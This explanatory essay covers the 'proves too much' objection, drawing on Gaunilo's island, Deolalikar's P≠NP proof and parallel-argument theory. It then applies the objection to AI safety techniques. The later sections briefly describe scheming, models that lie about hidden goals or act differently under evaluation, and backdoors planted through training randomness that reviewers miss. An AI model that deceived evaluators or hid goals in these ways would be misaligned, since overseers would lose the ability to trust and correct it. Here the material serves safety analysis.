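# The objection that an argument proves too much, in debates about AI safety

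## What it means to say that an argument proves too much

An argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning would also establish something everybody knows to be false, which means nobody can trust the reasoning as it stands. Philosophers have raised this objection since at least the eleventh century. It suits debates about artificial intelligence because many claims there can't be checked directly, since they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

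Here is an invented illustration. Somebody argues that an AI system cannot be dangerous because it only produces text. But a written order to bomb a city is only text, and so is the source code of a computer virus. If being only text made a thing harmless, no written order and no computer program would be dangerous, and plainly some are. Something is wrong with the reasoning, and one can see this before looking at the AI system at all. (The comparison with programs is not far-fetched. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of the science, AI systems can generate harmful code.)

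The target argument is the one under attack, here the argument about the AI system. The parallel argument uses the same reasoning on a different subject, here orders and programs. The unwanted consequence is the false conclusion that the parallel argument leads to, here that no written order is dangerous. The proves-too-much objection is the reply as a whole.

### Premises, validity and reductio ad absurdum

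An argument offers some statements, its premises, as grounds for another statement, its conclusion. Written out in full, the argument about text has two premises, and the speaker voiced only one of them:

1. This system only produces text.
2. Nothing that only produces text can be dangerous.
3. So this system cannot be dangerous.

This argument is deductive, meaning that whoever offers it claims that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, a Stanford teaching page, explains that someone who offers an inductive argument claims only that the premises give some grounds for the conclusion.

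A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, so this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* is valid: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. An argument with a false conclusion must therefore have a false premise or an invalid step.

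The same entry has a pair of examples that comes very close to the proves-too-much objection. In the first, every pope lives in the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so John Paul II is a pope. Every line of that was true during his papacy, and it looks like a decent argument. The second has the same form: all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. This shows that the form is invalid, so the argument about John Paul II was invalid too, even though he was a pope.

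The objection is related to reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim by supposing it is true and deriving an absurdity from it. Nicholas Rescher gives division by zero as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*. Suppose that x is some number other than zero, and that x divided by zero gives a definite quantity Q. Then x equals zero times Q. But zero times anything is zero, so x is zero, which contradicts the starting point. Dividing x by zero therefore can't give a definite quantity.

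Rescher counts three kinds of result as absurd: contradictions, falsehoods and implausibilities. Mathematicians usually mean only contradictions. The objection that an argument proves too much usually relies on one of the other two. For example, "no written order is dangerous" is false but involves no logical contradiction. The objection is therefore no stronger than our confidence that the unwanted consequence is false.

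One can also reduce a rule or a way of reasoning to absurdity, which Rescher illustrates with an imagined lawsuit. A man's will gives his sister any three of the valuables in his estate and leaves the rest to his daughter. The estate consists of a town house, $30,000 in the bank, a share in the family business and several pieces of costume jewelry. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace. The executor refuses, and Rescher expects a judge to side with him because the sister's reading of the will would also have let her take the house, the money and the business, which would in effect disinherit the daughter. The objection is to what the sister's reading would allow, since her actual choice left the daughter a good deal.

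Developers train a modern AI system by running it on many examples or tasks and adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so people can disagree about what the system has learned. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Scheming means behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. AAP's release reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A system would need that ability to scheme, but it could have it without any hidden goal.

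A safety technique is any method proposed for making an AI system safe to build or use. The term is broad. The research areas in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include assessing the risk of losing control of a system, defining what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified. Anyone who proposes a technique also has to argue that it will work, and that argument has premises.

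### Anselm's God and Gaunilo's island

The classic example of the objection is a reply to Anselm of Canterbury, who tried in the *Proslogion* of 1078 to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. He took this to be the idea of a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. Anselm reasoned that even "the fool" who denies God's existence understands those words and so has such a being in his mind. Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, soon wrote *In Behalf of the Fool*, which argued that the proof would work equally well for an island. Anselm disputed this in his reply.

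The island is a lost one, more excellent than every inhabited country. In *Gaunilo’s reply to Anselm*, Speaks (2005) sets out the two arguments in six matching steps, roughly as follows.

| | Anselm | Gaunilo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Definition | God is the greatest being that anyone can conceive. | The Lost Island is the greatest island that anyone can conceive. |
| 2. Supposition to refute | God exists only in the mind. | The Lost Island exists only in the mind. |
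| 3. Premise | It is greater to exist in reality than only in the mind. | The same. |
| 4. Premise | One can conceive of God as existing in reality. | One can conceive of the Lost Island as existing in reality. |
| 5. From 2, 3 and 4 | One can conceive of a being greater than God. | One can conceive of an island greater than the Lost Island. |
| 6. From 1 and 5 | One can conceive of a being greater than the greatest conceivable being. | One can conceive of an island greater than the greatest conceivable island. |

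Step 6 is impossible in both columns, so the supposition in step 2 must be false, and the thing in question exists in reality as well as in the mind. But there is no such island. Gaunilo wrote that if a man tried to convince him in this way that the island existed, he would think the man was joking, or else he would not know which of them was the greater fool.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* explains the consequence for Anselm. The two arguments have the same form, so either both are valid or neither is. If neither is valid, Anselm's proof fails. If both are, his defender has to find a true premise in Anselm's argument whose counterpart in the other argument is false.

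Anselm thought the argument about God differed from the one about the lost island because only God cannot be conceived not to exist. He promised that if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything other than the greatest conceivable being, he would find the lost island and give it to that person, "not to be lost again." Much later, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense because one more palm tree always improves an island, whereas knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer: beyond some point, more palm trees just crowd the island. The parallel argument can also use the highest conceivable score in a test instead of an island. Still, Anselm and Plantinga were right to look for a difference, because the objection works only if the parallel argument matches the target argument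 in the respects that matter.

### Bigfoot, and whose fallacy it is

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) gives a more everyday example in *Proving Too Much*. Someone argues that you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. Alexander replies that it is also impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so the same reasoning would forbid anyone to disbelieve in Bigfoot. As with the argument about text, the parallel exposes an unstated premise. Here the premise is that you may not disbelieve in something until you have disproved it, which hardly anyone accepts once they see it written down.

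Alexander loves the tactic because it can defeat a complicated argument in seconds, without anyone first having to sort out the concepts in it. Some of his readers found it too quick to be fair.

Alexander's opening sentence begins "The fallacy of Proving Too Much is when you challenge an argument", which, read literally, attributes the fallacy to the challenger. A reader asked how this could be a fallacy when Alexander evidently considered it a valid technique. Alexander conceded that he had done a poor job of distinguishing the fallacy, which is having an argument that proves too much, from the technique of pointing that out. So someone who reasons from the impossibility of disproving God commits the fallacy, and bringing up Bigfoot in response is legitimate.

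Another reader refined this idea by suggesting that proving too much is a sign of a fallacy somewhere in the argument, rather than a fallacy in its own right. That seems right, and it explains why the objection is so quick to make and why it settles less than people often suppose.

### What the objection leaves open

The objection takes away one reason for believing a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. If an argument for God would equally prove that Bigfoot exists, the argument fails, but that isn't evidence against God. Similarly, the argument about John Paul II was worthless even though he was a pope. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can reject a conclusion merely by discovering a flaw in one argument for it.

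Gaunilo is the best example of somebody who rejected an argument while apparently believing its conclusion. He was a monk, and Anselm's reply described him as a Catholic who spoke for the fool but was no fool himself. Gaunilo warmly praised the rest of Anselm's book and only wanted its opening "reasoned more cogently". His island example also did not refute every argument of Anselm's general type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether somebody will find one that works.

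Concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it is fallacious goes further than Gaunilo did, and is a mistake called the argument from fallacy. Henry Coppée makes it in his 1850 rhetoric manual, in a definition quoted in Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*. He writes that when an argument also proves something absurd, "the first conclusion is invalidated". The saying "he that proves too much, proves nothing", which Mizrahi found in an 1879 textbook, is correct, because the conclusion has lost only the support of that argument.

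Refuting the conclusion takes a second argument. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Alexander's post, quoted a passage from the book *Good and Real* that distinguishes invalidating an argument from countering it. Invalidating an argument means showing that a premise is false or that a step does not follow. Countering it means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, and a firm rebuttal of a false conclusion needs both.

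The reply about written orders removes one reason for calling the AI system safe. It does not show that the system is dangerous, since the system might do nothing except write crossword clues. How much the lost reason matters depends on what other reasons there were. If there were none, the person deciding whether to release the system now has no argument for its safety, which is a serious result.

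Cunningham also pointed out that a successful objection does not show where the flaw is. Speaks makes the same point in his lecture notes on the island. Even someone who accepts the parallel knows only that Anselm's argument goes wrong somewhere, which Speaks calls "a bit unsatisfying".

Mizrahi distinguishes three things that an objector might mean. If the target argument is valid, the parallel's false conclusion is supposed to show that one of the target's premises is false. If the target's premises are true, it is supposed to show that the target is invalid. If the target gave only inconclusive support for its conclusion, an implausible conclusion in the parallel shows that this kind of support is not enough to settle the matter. The island example could be used for either of the first two, and it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Mizrahi's account of the first is a little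 hasty. A false premise in the argument about the island implies a false premise in the argument about God only if the two premises must be true or false together, and Plantinga tried to show with his palm trees that they need not be.

Philosophers have tried ever since to identify Anselm's exact error. Gaunilo himself suggested that the fool understands only the words, so God is not in his mind in the way Anselm needs. Kant objected that existence is not a real predicate, meaning roughly that saying a thing exists does not describe it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven such diagnoses and finds that almost all of them require more controversial assumptions than a non-believer needs to reject the argument. Yet there is fairly wide agreement, even among theists, that no known argument of this type succeeds. Bertrand Russell observed in 1946 that it is much easier to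 become convinced that these arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

A parallel argument is mainly useful to people who are sure that an argument is wrong but cannot yet say why. Anyone who can show that a premise is false, or that a step does not follow, has a better objection. In the argument that an AI system is harmless because it only produces text, the mistake is easy to find. The argument assumes that text cannot do harm, but text can do harm when a person obeys it or a machine runs it. We therefore need to know who or what will act on the system's output.

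## The form of the objection and the conditions it must meet

The target argument starts from premises about some subject, a, and reaches a conclusion about a. The parallel argument has b wherever the target has a, and its conclusion about b is false. With a single premise it looks like this:

| Target argument | Parallel argument |
| --- | --- |
| a has property F. | b has property F. |
| So a has property H. | So b has property H. |
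| (People dispute this.) | (Everybody knows this is false.) |

Trudy Govier (1985) reprints a good example in *Logical Analogies*. Norman Podhoretz had written that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger answered that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. Here a is marijuana, b is water, F is the property of having been used by nearly all heroin addicts before they used heroin, and H is the property of leading people to heroin.

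Govier thinks the technique works best when the second argument is clearly parallel and clearly flawed. André Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, makes the strength of the refutation depend on how clearly the arguments are parallel, how clearly the premises about b are true, and how clearly the conclusion about b is false. That suggests three conditions:

- Every premise that the target argument uses must hold of b at least as well as it holds of a.
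- People must know that the conclusion about b is false, on grounds that do not depend on who is right about a.
- The opponent must rely on the reasoning as the objector states it.

The objector wants to show that the reasoning is at fault, and each condition rules out another explanation. If a premise is false of b, that premise may have produced the false conclusion, and the objection does not affect the argument about a. If the conclusion about b might be true, there may be no error to explain. If the opponent reasons differently, the objector has refuted an argument the opponent did not make.

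Heidelberger's reply does well on all these conditions. The premise fits water even better than marijuana, since every addict drank water first, and nobody thinks that water leads to heroin. It is less certain that Podhoretz relied only on this premise. The quoted passage gives no other reason, but Govier declines to say how best to read it.

### How the objection goes wrong

Juthe reports a parallel argument by James Fieser that seems to fail because a premise is false of the parallel case. Fieser was responding to an argument for God, which says that the conditions that sustain life on earth are probable if God exists and improbable if he does not, and that we should accept whichever hypothesis makes the outcome more probable. Fieser replaced the conditions for life with the technology for building pyramids, and God with aliens. But that technology isn't improbable without aliens, since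 the Egyptians left quarries and tools behind. A believer can therefore reject the argument for aliens without giving up any part of the argument for God.

A lottery makes a better parallel. Suppose Mrs Jones won. Her win was very likely if somebody rigged the draw for her, and had a one in ten million chance if nobody did. By the same rule, we should conclude that somebody rigged the draw for her, and for practically every other lottery winner in history. Here the premises are true, so the fault must be in the rule, which leaves out how likely a rigged draw was in the first place.

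Another of Juthe's examples persuades only some audiences. Harry Gensler argued that if you are consistent and think abortion is normally permissible, you will consent to the idea of your having been aborted. You don't consent to that, so you can't consistently think abortion is normally permissible. Bryan Wilson replied that the same reasoning condemns contraception, since you also don't consent to the idea of your conception having been prevented. Juthe expects most people to reject that conclusion. But many people do think contraception is wrong, and Wilson's reply gives them no reason to doubt Gensler's argument. The reply would also fail if Wilson's only ground for allowing contraception were that nothing before birth matters morally, because he and Gensler disagree about that.

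The last way the objection can fail is by attacking a straw man. Suppose a doctor says that Jane has measles because she has red spots and a fever. Somebody objects that by this reasoning Tom had measles last year, when his spots and fever came from chickenpox. But the doctor claimed only that spots and fever are a fair sign of measles, and one exception doesn't disprove that. A good objection would need to show that the sign is usually wrong in cases like Jane's, for instance because there is a chickenpox outbreak in her school.

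### Faulty steps and false premises

Some parallels show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. The philosopher Ted Sider, quoted by Juthe, used one against an argument for souls. The argument is that necessarily, if I go on existing without any of my previous physical stuff, I have a soul; it is possible that I go on existing in that way; therefore I have a soul. Sider's parallel is that necessarily, if something is a bachelor, it is unmarried; it is possible that Bill Clinton is a bachelor; therefore Bill Clinton is unmarried. Both premises of the parallel are true (Clinton could have stayed single), but the conclusion is false. So the step from "possibly" to "actually" is invalid, and defending the premises about souls won't repair the argument.

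Other parallels discredit a premise rather than a step in the reasoning. In the most famous one, Judith Jarvis Thomson responds to an opponent who argues that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that this right outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens in her own body, so nobody may perform an abortion. Thomson asks you to imagine that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. The violinist is also a person, so the opponent's premises imply that you may not disconnect him, and Thomson expects you to find that outrageous.

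Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, conclude that Thomson's analogy fails. They point out that pregnancy has a definite length and does not generally confine a woman to bed, invade her privacy or ruin her financially. Juthe adds that disconnecting the violinist looks more like letting him die than like killing him, and that parents have duties to their children that nobody has to a stranger. These differences matter a good deal to Thomson's own conclusion, that a woman may end a pregnancy that results from rape. They do much less to help her opponent, whose premise was that the right to life outweighs the right to one's body. That premise doesn't mention confinement or parenthood, as it would have to if those differences were important.

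A parallel can also work without anyone knowing in advance which conclusion is false. Michael Huemer used one like this against one of Hume's arguments about perception. Hume's premise, in Huemer's reconstruction, is that if we are directly aware of a thing, it is the way it appears. What we are aware of seems to shrink as we walk away from a table, and the real table doesn't shrink, so we are aware only of a mental image. Huemer kept the premise and added that what we are aware of seems to be the real table, so it is the real table. The two conclusions contradict each other, so if the other premises are as obvious as they look, we have to reject the shared premise.

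### Is such a refutation deductive?

Argumentation theorists disagree about what makes two arguments parallel. The textbook answer, which Juthe quotes from the logician Irving Copi, is that they have exactly the same logical form. On this view, a parallel with true premises and a false conclusion refutes the original argument deductively by showing that its form is invalid, as the example of the Earth and the basketball did for the argument about John Paul II.

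Govier doubts that this covers everything people do with parallels. In one of her examples, the British doctor Penelope Leach criticizes the argument that group care is acceptable for very young children because they adapt to it. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother dies also adapts. Nobody concludes that this is good for her. Both arguments move from "they can adapt" to "it is acceptable", but logicians don't count "adapt" and "acceptable" as logical words, as they do "all" and "if". Govier concludes that the connection under attack has to be general but need not be formal. The target doesn't have to be deductive either, since Podhoretz was reasoning inductively from a correlation to a cause.

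Woods and Hudak describe such refutations as arguments about arguments. Somebody claims that arguments A and B share a structure that gives their premises the same bearing on their conclusions, so A and B are either both good or both bad. A difference between the two subjects breaks the parallel only if it affects how well the premises support the conclusion. Woods and Hudak admit that "structure" is a much looser notion for the violinist argument than for a textbook syllogism, and that people can dispute whether somebody has specified it properly. Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, accepts their description but thinks the account runs into problems once people have to weigh reasons against each other.

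The philosopher Bruce Waller defends the deductive view by adding a principle to the argument from analogy. In his version, we agree about one case, and the most plausible reason for our agreement is some principle C. Because C also covers a second case, consistency requires us to judge the second case the same way. Govier objects that Waller has confused the argument somebody gave with a philosopher's reconstruction of it, since many people who offer an analogy never state such a principle.

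Juthe goes further and denies that the two arguments need to share a logical form. His evidence is J. L. Mackie's reply to an argument for God that Henry Sidgwick set out but did not endorse. The argument's premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what best secures my own happiness, and that it is also always what morality requires. Happiness and morality will sometimes conflict unless some moral government runs the universe, so there is such a government. Mackie imagined a general who accepts that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, he must withdraw or lose his army. The general also believes that he must not lose his army, and that he must not withdraw, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

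Juthe observes that Sidgwick's argument is valid on its face and the general's is not, yet the general's blunder discredits Sidgwick's argument. He infers that Sidgwick's argument has a hidden false premise, that what it is rational to do can settle a question of fact. The diagnosis is good, but the logic is odd, because a valid argument needs no hidden premise. It seems simpler to say that nobody is entitled to both of Sidgwick's claims about what he has most reason to do until he knows whether the universe has a moral government, just as the general can't settle his orders until he knows where the enemy is.

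The deductive view seems to have lost support. Freeman also holds that analogies with imagined cases are neither deductive nor inductive, and Govier, in later comments on *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, senses some consensus that they are not deductive. But Bermejo-Luque finds Govier's terminology misleading and keeps a category of deductive analogical arguments. Waller is probably wrong about what people are doing when they first offer a parallel, but he is right about what to do when somebody disputes it, because somebody then has to say what the target argument relies on, and the surest way to do that is to write it down.

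### Four ways to reply

Someone in Podhoretz's position can reply to the objection in four ways.

Someone defending the target argument can deny the parallel by naming a premise that the argument uses and that is false of the parallel case, b. The believer can do this with Fieser's aliens. Podhoretz can't do it with water, because the only premise he stated is true of water. Saying that marijuana is a drug and water isn't would not be enough, because his argument didn't use that difference.

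Someone who faces this objection can narrow a premise so that it no longer has the unwanted consequence. Podhoretz might say that people who smoke marijuana are much more likely to take up heroin than people who don't. Nobody can say that of water, since everyone drinks it. This is often the most useful reply, but the narrowed premise needs evidence of its own. Podhoretz would need figures for people who never smoked marijuana, and counting heroin addicts won't supply them. Similarly, someone who claims only that text is harmless if no person or machine acts on it has to show that none will act on the AI system's output.

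Someone defending an argument against this objection can accept the consequence. Nobody would accept it in the water case, but an opponent of contraception can readily do so in reply to Wilson. This is reasonable only if the defender has better grounds for the premises than other people have for rejecting the consequence.

Or he can withdraw the argument, and go on believing for other reasons that marijuana is dangerous.

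### Deolalikar's proof and the easy problem

Mathematicians use this objection on each other and can often check its conditions exactly. The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, says he has used it to reject more of his own proof attempts than he cares to admit. One of his readers tells of a young Berkeley professor who telephoned the number theorist Serge Lang because he thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Lang asked which properties of the function he had used. When he heard the list, Lang said the proof must contain an error, because the conclusion was false for another function with all of those properties.

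Lipton was writing about Vinay Deolalikar, an HP Labs researcher who circulated a paper of about a hundred pages in August 2010 claiming to prove that P does not equal NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that fast. If P equalled NP, any solution that could be checked in polynomial time could also be found in polynomial time. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, Stephen Cook, who first formulated the question, called the paper a relatively serious claim, and a dozen or so leading researchers dropped their own work for a week to examine it.

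The paper was about k-SAT, a problem with variables that can each be 0 or 1 and a list of conditions that each mention k of the variables. With k = 3, a condition might be "x is 1, or y is 0, or z is 1". The question is whether any assignment of 0s and 1s meets every condition. Checking one assignment is quick, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ of them. 2-SAT has a fast algorithm, but for k = 3 and above the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A proof that k-SAT has no such algorithm would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. In random k-SAT, the conditions are chosen at random.

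XORSAT is the same except that each condition fixes whether the sum of its variables is odd or even. (XOR stands for "exclusive or", which for two variables means that exactly one of them is 1.) If we write 1 for odd and 0 for even, each condition becomes an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0:

- x + y + z = 1
- x + y + w = 0
- y + z + w = 1

Adding the top two equations cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Substituting that into the bottom one gives y = 0. Then w must equal x, and z must be the opposite of x, so there are exactly two solutions, one with x = 0 and one with x = 1. Adding equations to eliminate variables is called Gaussian elimination. For a thousand variables and about as many equations, it takes on the order of a billion steps, which a computer does easily, so XORSAT is in P.

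Deolalikar's argument, in rough outline, was this:

1. If a polynomial-time algorithm could solve k-SAT, a fairly small number of independent parameters would be enough to describe the solutions.
2. For random k-SAT with k of 9 or more, no such short description exists.
3. So no polynomial-time algorithm solves k-SAT.

His support for the second line came from statistical physics, which studies how the solutions of random problems spread out and form clusters. The critics' point was that the solutions of random XORSAT have similar statistical properties. If those properties are all that the proof uses, one can replace k-SAT with XORSAT throughout and prove that XORSAT is not in P, which is false. Scott Aaronson, in *The ethics of scientific betting*, called this the simplest sanity check for any attempted proof that P differs from NP. (He had also promised Deolalikar $200,000 if the proof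 won the million-dollar prize for the problem.)

The consequence is certainly false, because anyone can run Gaussian elimination. If the critics had instead said that the proof also implies that factoring large numbers is hard, Deolalikar could have claimed a second theorem, since nobody knew whether factoring is in P. Lipton would still have worried, because a method that looks weak should not settle two hard open problems.

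One of Aaronson's readers questioned whether Deolalikar relied on the reasoning that the critics attributed to him. Perhaps he used the statistics only to derive a contradiction from the assumption that P equals NP, in which case XORSAT would be irrelevant. The proof would still fail, because the same steps would derive the same contradiction from the assumption that XORSAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, and XORSAT does have one.

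Deolalikar denied the parallel. He wrote that the solutions of XORSAT have a short description because its equations are linear, whereas k-SAT lacks "properties such as linearity". This is the right kind of reply, since it names a premise that is false of XORSAT, but he also needed a reason to believe that the premise was true of k-SAT. The clusters couldn't be that reason if XORSAT had the same clusters and still had a short description. One of Lipton's readers compared the paper to a blueprint for a car that would supposedly run equally well on tap water, and Deolalikar's answer amounted to saying that everyone knows cars can't run on water. Another reader pointed out that k-SAT might have a short description that nobody had found yet, perhaps because it was in P, and that Deolalikar was in effect assuming his conclusion.

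The computer scientist Ryan Williams found a second parallel, which can't be dismissed by pointing to linearity. Lipton and Regan (2010), in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*, explain it for a variant of k-SAT. The idea is to start with a k-SAT problem and one of its solutions. Wherever that solution gives a variable the value 1, we swap 0 and 1 for that variable in all the conditions. The new problem has "all zeros" as a solution, and its other solutions are the old ones with the same digits flipped. If the old solutions were 10 and 11, for example, the new ones are 00 and 01. The distances between solutions and the clusters they form don't change. Yet if we know that a problem has either the all-zeros solution or none, we can settle it by trying all zeros. An argument based only on how the solutions are arranged therefore can't distinguish these trivial problems from hard ones. Lipton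 and Regan mention some doubt that this carries over to the probability distributions Deolalikar used, but they thought it could.

Neither parallel showed which step of the proof was wrong, and one of Lipton's readers asked whether a critic shouldn't be able to identify the faulty step. Others did so within the week. Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic the paper used, found that the class of problems the paper called P was really a much smaller class. The mathematician Terence Tao found that Deolalikar's notion of a short description was unreliable, because a description that is short with extra variables may not stay short without them. Lipton and Regan thought Immerman's point could be fatal to the proof.

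Deolalikar did not withdraw the proof during the following year. In a comment under Lipton's *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* (2010), a reader quoted Deolalikar's web page, where he said he had fixed every issue in a revised manuscript. He had not circulated the manuscript by August 2011, and a reader commenting on Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (2011) suggested treating this as effectively a withdrawal.

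### Counterexamples, slippery slopes and hypocrisy

A counterexample refutes a general claim, whether or not anyone has argued for it. In an example from Woods and Hudak, Bill says that ravens are black and Sue answers that albinos aren't. Sue has said nothing about Bill's reasons. The proves-too-much objection, by contrast, targets the reasons someone gave. The two are similar when the target argument depends on a general premise, because b is then a counterexample to that premise.

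Juthe thinks it is sometimes better to present a parallel as a counterexample. A Swedish local newspaper asked readers who saw privacy only as an obstacle to catching criminals why they locked the lavatory door. A supporter of internet surveillance will answer that you can't compare lavatories with the internet, and the discussion will make no progress. Juthe would offer the lavatory door as a counterexample to the claim that people with nothing to hide should not mind surveillance. The supporter then has to say what he believes instead. This is close to Waller's advice to write the principle down.

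A slippery slope argument is a prediction. Someone who says that legalizing marijuana will lead to legalizing heroin is making a claim about voters and politicians, so the history of drug laws is relevant evidence. The objection that an argument for legalizing marijuana proves too much, because it would equally justify legalizing heroin, involves no prediction. It would be just as good if everyone were certain that heroin would stay illegal.

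The objection that an argument proves too much is a criticism of the argument, whoever makes it, unlike a charge of hypocrisy, which is about the person. Juthe imagines someone who wants marijuana legalized because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. One opponent replies, "But you said earlier that the law should forbid every drug that shortens life." This shows that the speaker is inconsistent, but it doesn't weaken the argument, and somebody who never said that could make the same argument. Another opponent criticizes the argument itself by replying that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal, so by the same reasoning driving without a seat belt should be legal too. As Juthe says, whether this reply works in a conversation still depends on what the other person believes, and somebody who opposes seat belt laws will just agree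 with it.

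## Testing a safety technique against a premise it relies on

Anyone who proposes a safety technique has some reason to expect it to work, and the reason usually includes a general claim about AI systems or about people. A general claim has consequences for many things besides the technique, and people have already observed some of those things. We can therefore test the claim before anyone has built the AI system in question. The premise test has five steps:

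1. State why the technique's supporters expect it to work.
2. Write down the premise at the strength the technique needs.
3. Work out what the premise implies about something people have already observed.
4. Check whether that is true.
5. If it is false, narrow the premise until it fits the facts, and ask whether the narrowed premise still supports the technique.

Suppose some developers plan to ask each new model whether it has hidden goals, and to release it if it answers no. They expect this to work because they think AI systems say what they believe. If so, models should never state things they know to be false. But they sometimes do, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes this kind of deception among ten failures that public benchmarks can measure. The developers could narrow the premise to models that have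 nothing to gain from lying. The narrower premise may well be true, but it doesn't support the technique, because a model with a hidden goal does have something to gain from lying about it.

People often skip the last step, which is the decisive one. A critic may refute the broad premise and conclude that the technique fails, although a narrower premise might still support it. A defender may retreat to a narrower premise and see that it is true, but not ask whether it is enough to support the technique.

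It is also easy to state the premise too strongly or too weakly. A critic who states it too strongly refutes a claim the technique never relied on. For example, a doctor can diagnose measles from spots and fever without assuming that those symptoms always mean measles, so an exception doesn't refute the diagnosis. A defender may instead state the premise so weakly that it passes every test but gives the technique no support.

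### Letting AI systems do alignment research

One popular plan is to have AI systems do most alignment research while people check it. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) sets out OpenAI's version, in which people only have to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve alignment once and for all. They can then concentrate on evaluating the system's work. This saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than producing it, and Leike thinks it is.

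He considers this a very general principle. Football fans who could never play professionally can see which team is winning. Shoppers who could never build a smartphone can tell which of two phones is better. Companies spend far less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that for a large class of problems it is fundamentally easier to check a solution than to find one.

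Leike's most relevant example is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on the paper in total. When the organisers had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, which Leike calls "incredibly high".

The committees' 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments for the finding that a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, each accepted about 11.5% that the other rejected. If that was half of what each accepted, each accepted about 23% of all papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree on about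 65% of them, mainly because both would reject most papers. So the reviewers' 12 hours produced some information, but not much. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, because two committees can make the same mistake.

Leike says his examples don't imply that the principle holds for alignment research, although he thinks they point strongly that way. He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He warns that work may be much harder to evaluate if its producer is trying to fool you. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it.

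The plan needs people to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, reliably enough to act on their judgment, in much less time than the research takes. Checking doesn't have to be easier than producing in every field for this to hold, and even if it were, checking alignment research might still be too hard for us. Leike supports the plan's premise mostly by appealing to the general principle that checking is easier than producing, so critics have tested that principle.

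### Tasks that are harder to check than to do

The critics' first complaint is about P and NP. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so if P differs from NP, some of those problems are hard to solve. That is much weaker than the general principle, and it leaves open whether alignment research is easy to check.

There is also a counterexample to the premise that checking is easier than producing. Suppose you ask someone for a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to produce, because a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. Checking is harder, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

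Defenders of the principle reply that in practice you would send back any program that didn't obviously stop. This is a good reply, and it works for other examples too. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers, say 89 and 97, to get 8,633. Someone who sees only the product has to search for its factors to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and with numbers hundreds of digits long the search can be hopeless. But if the producer supplies the factors along with the product, the check is easy. So the checker can insist on work that comes with its own evidence.

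Leike would apply the same policy to AI systems. If a system writes code that relies on an "intuition" it can't justify, people should throw the code out, even though the intuition might be correct. He admits that people would then have to use less efficient code or do the task themselves. The policy also assumes that people can recognise good evidence, which is easy when the evidence is the factors of a number but harder when it is an argument that an AI system will still behave well when it is much more capable.

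Defenders also say that their confidence comes from everyday experience, not from P and NP. For example, people can review a paper faster than they can write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Critics answer that these checks are easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, or investigators to catch most fraud. Defenders respond that a decent chance of catching bad work is enough to delegate.

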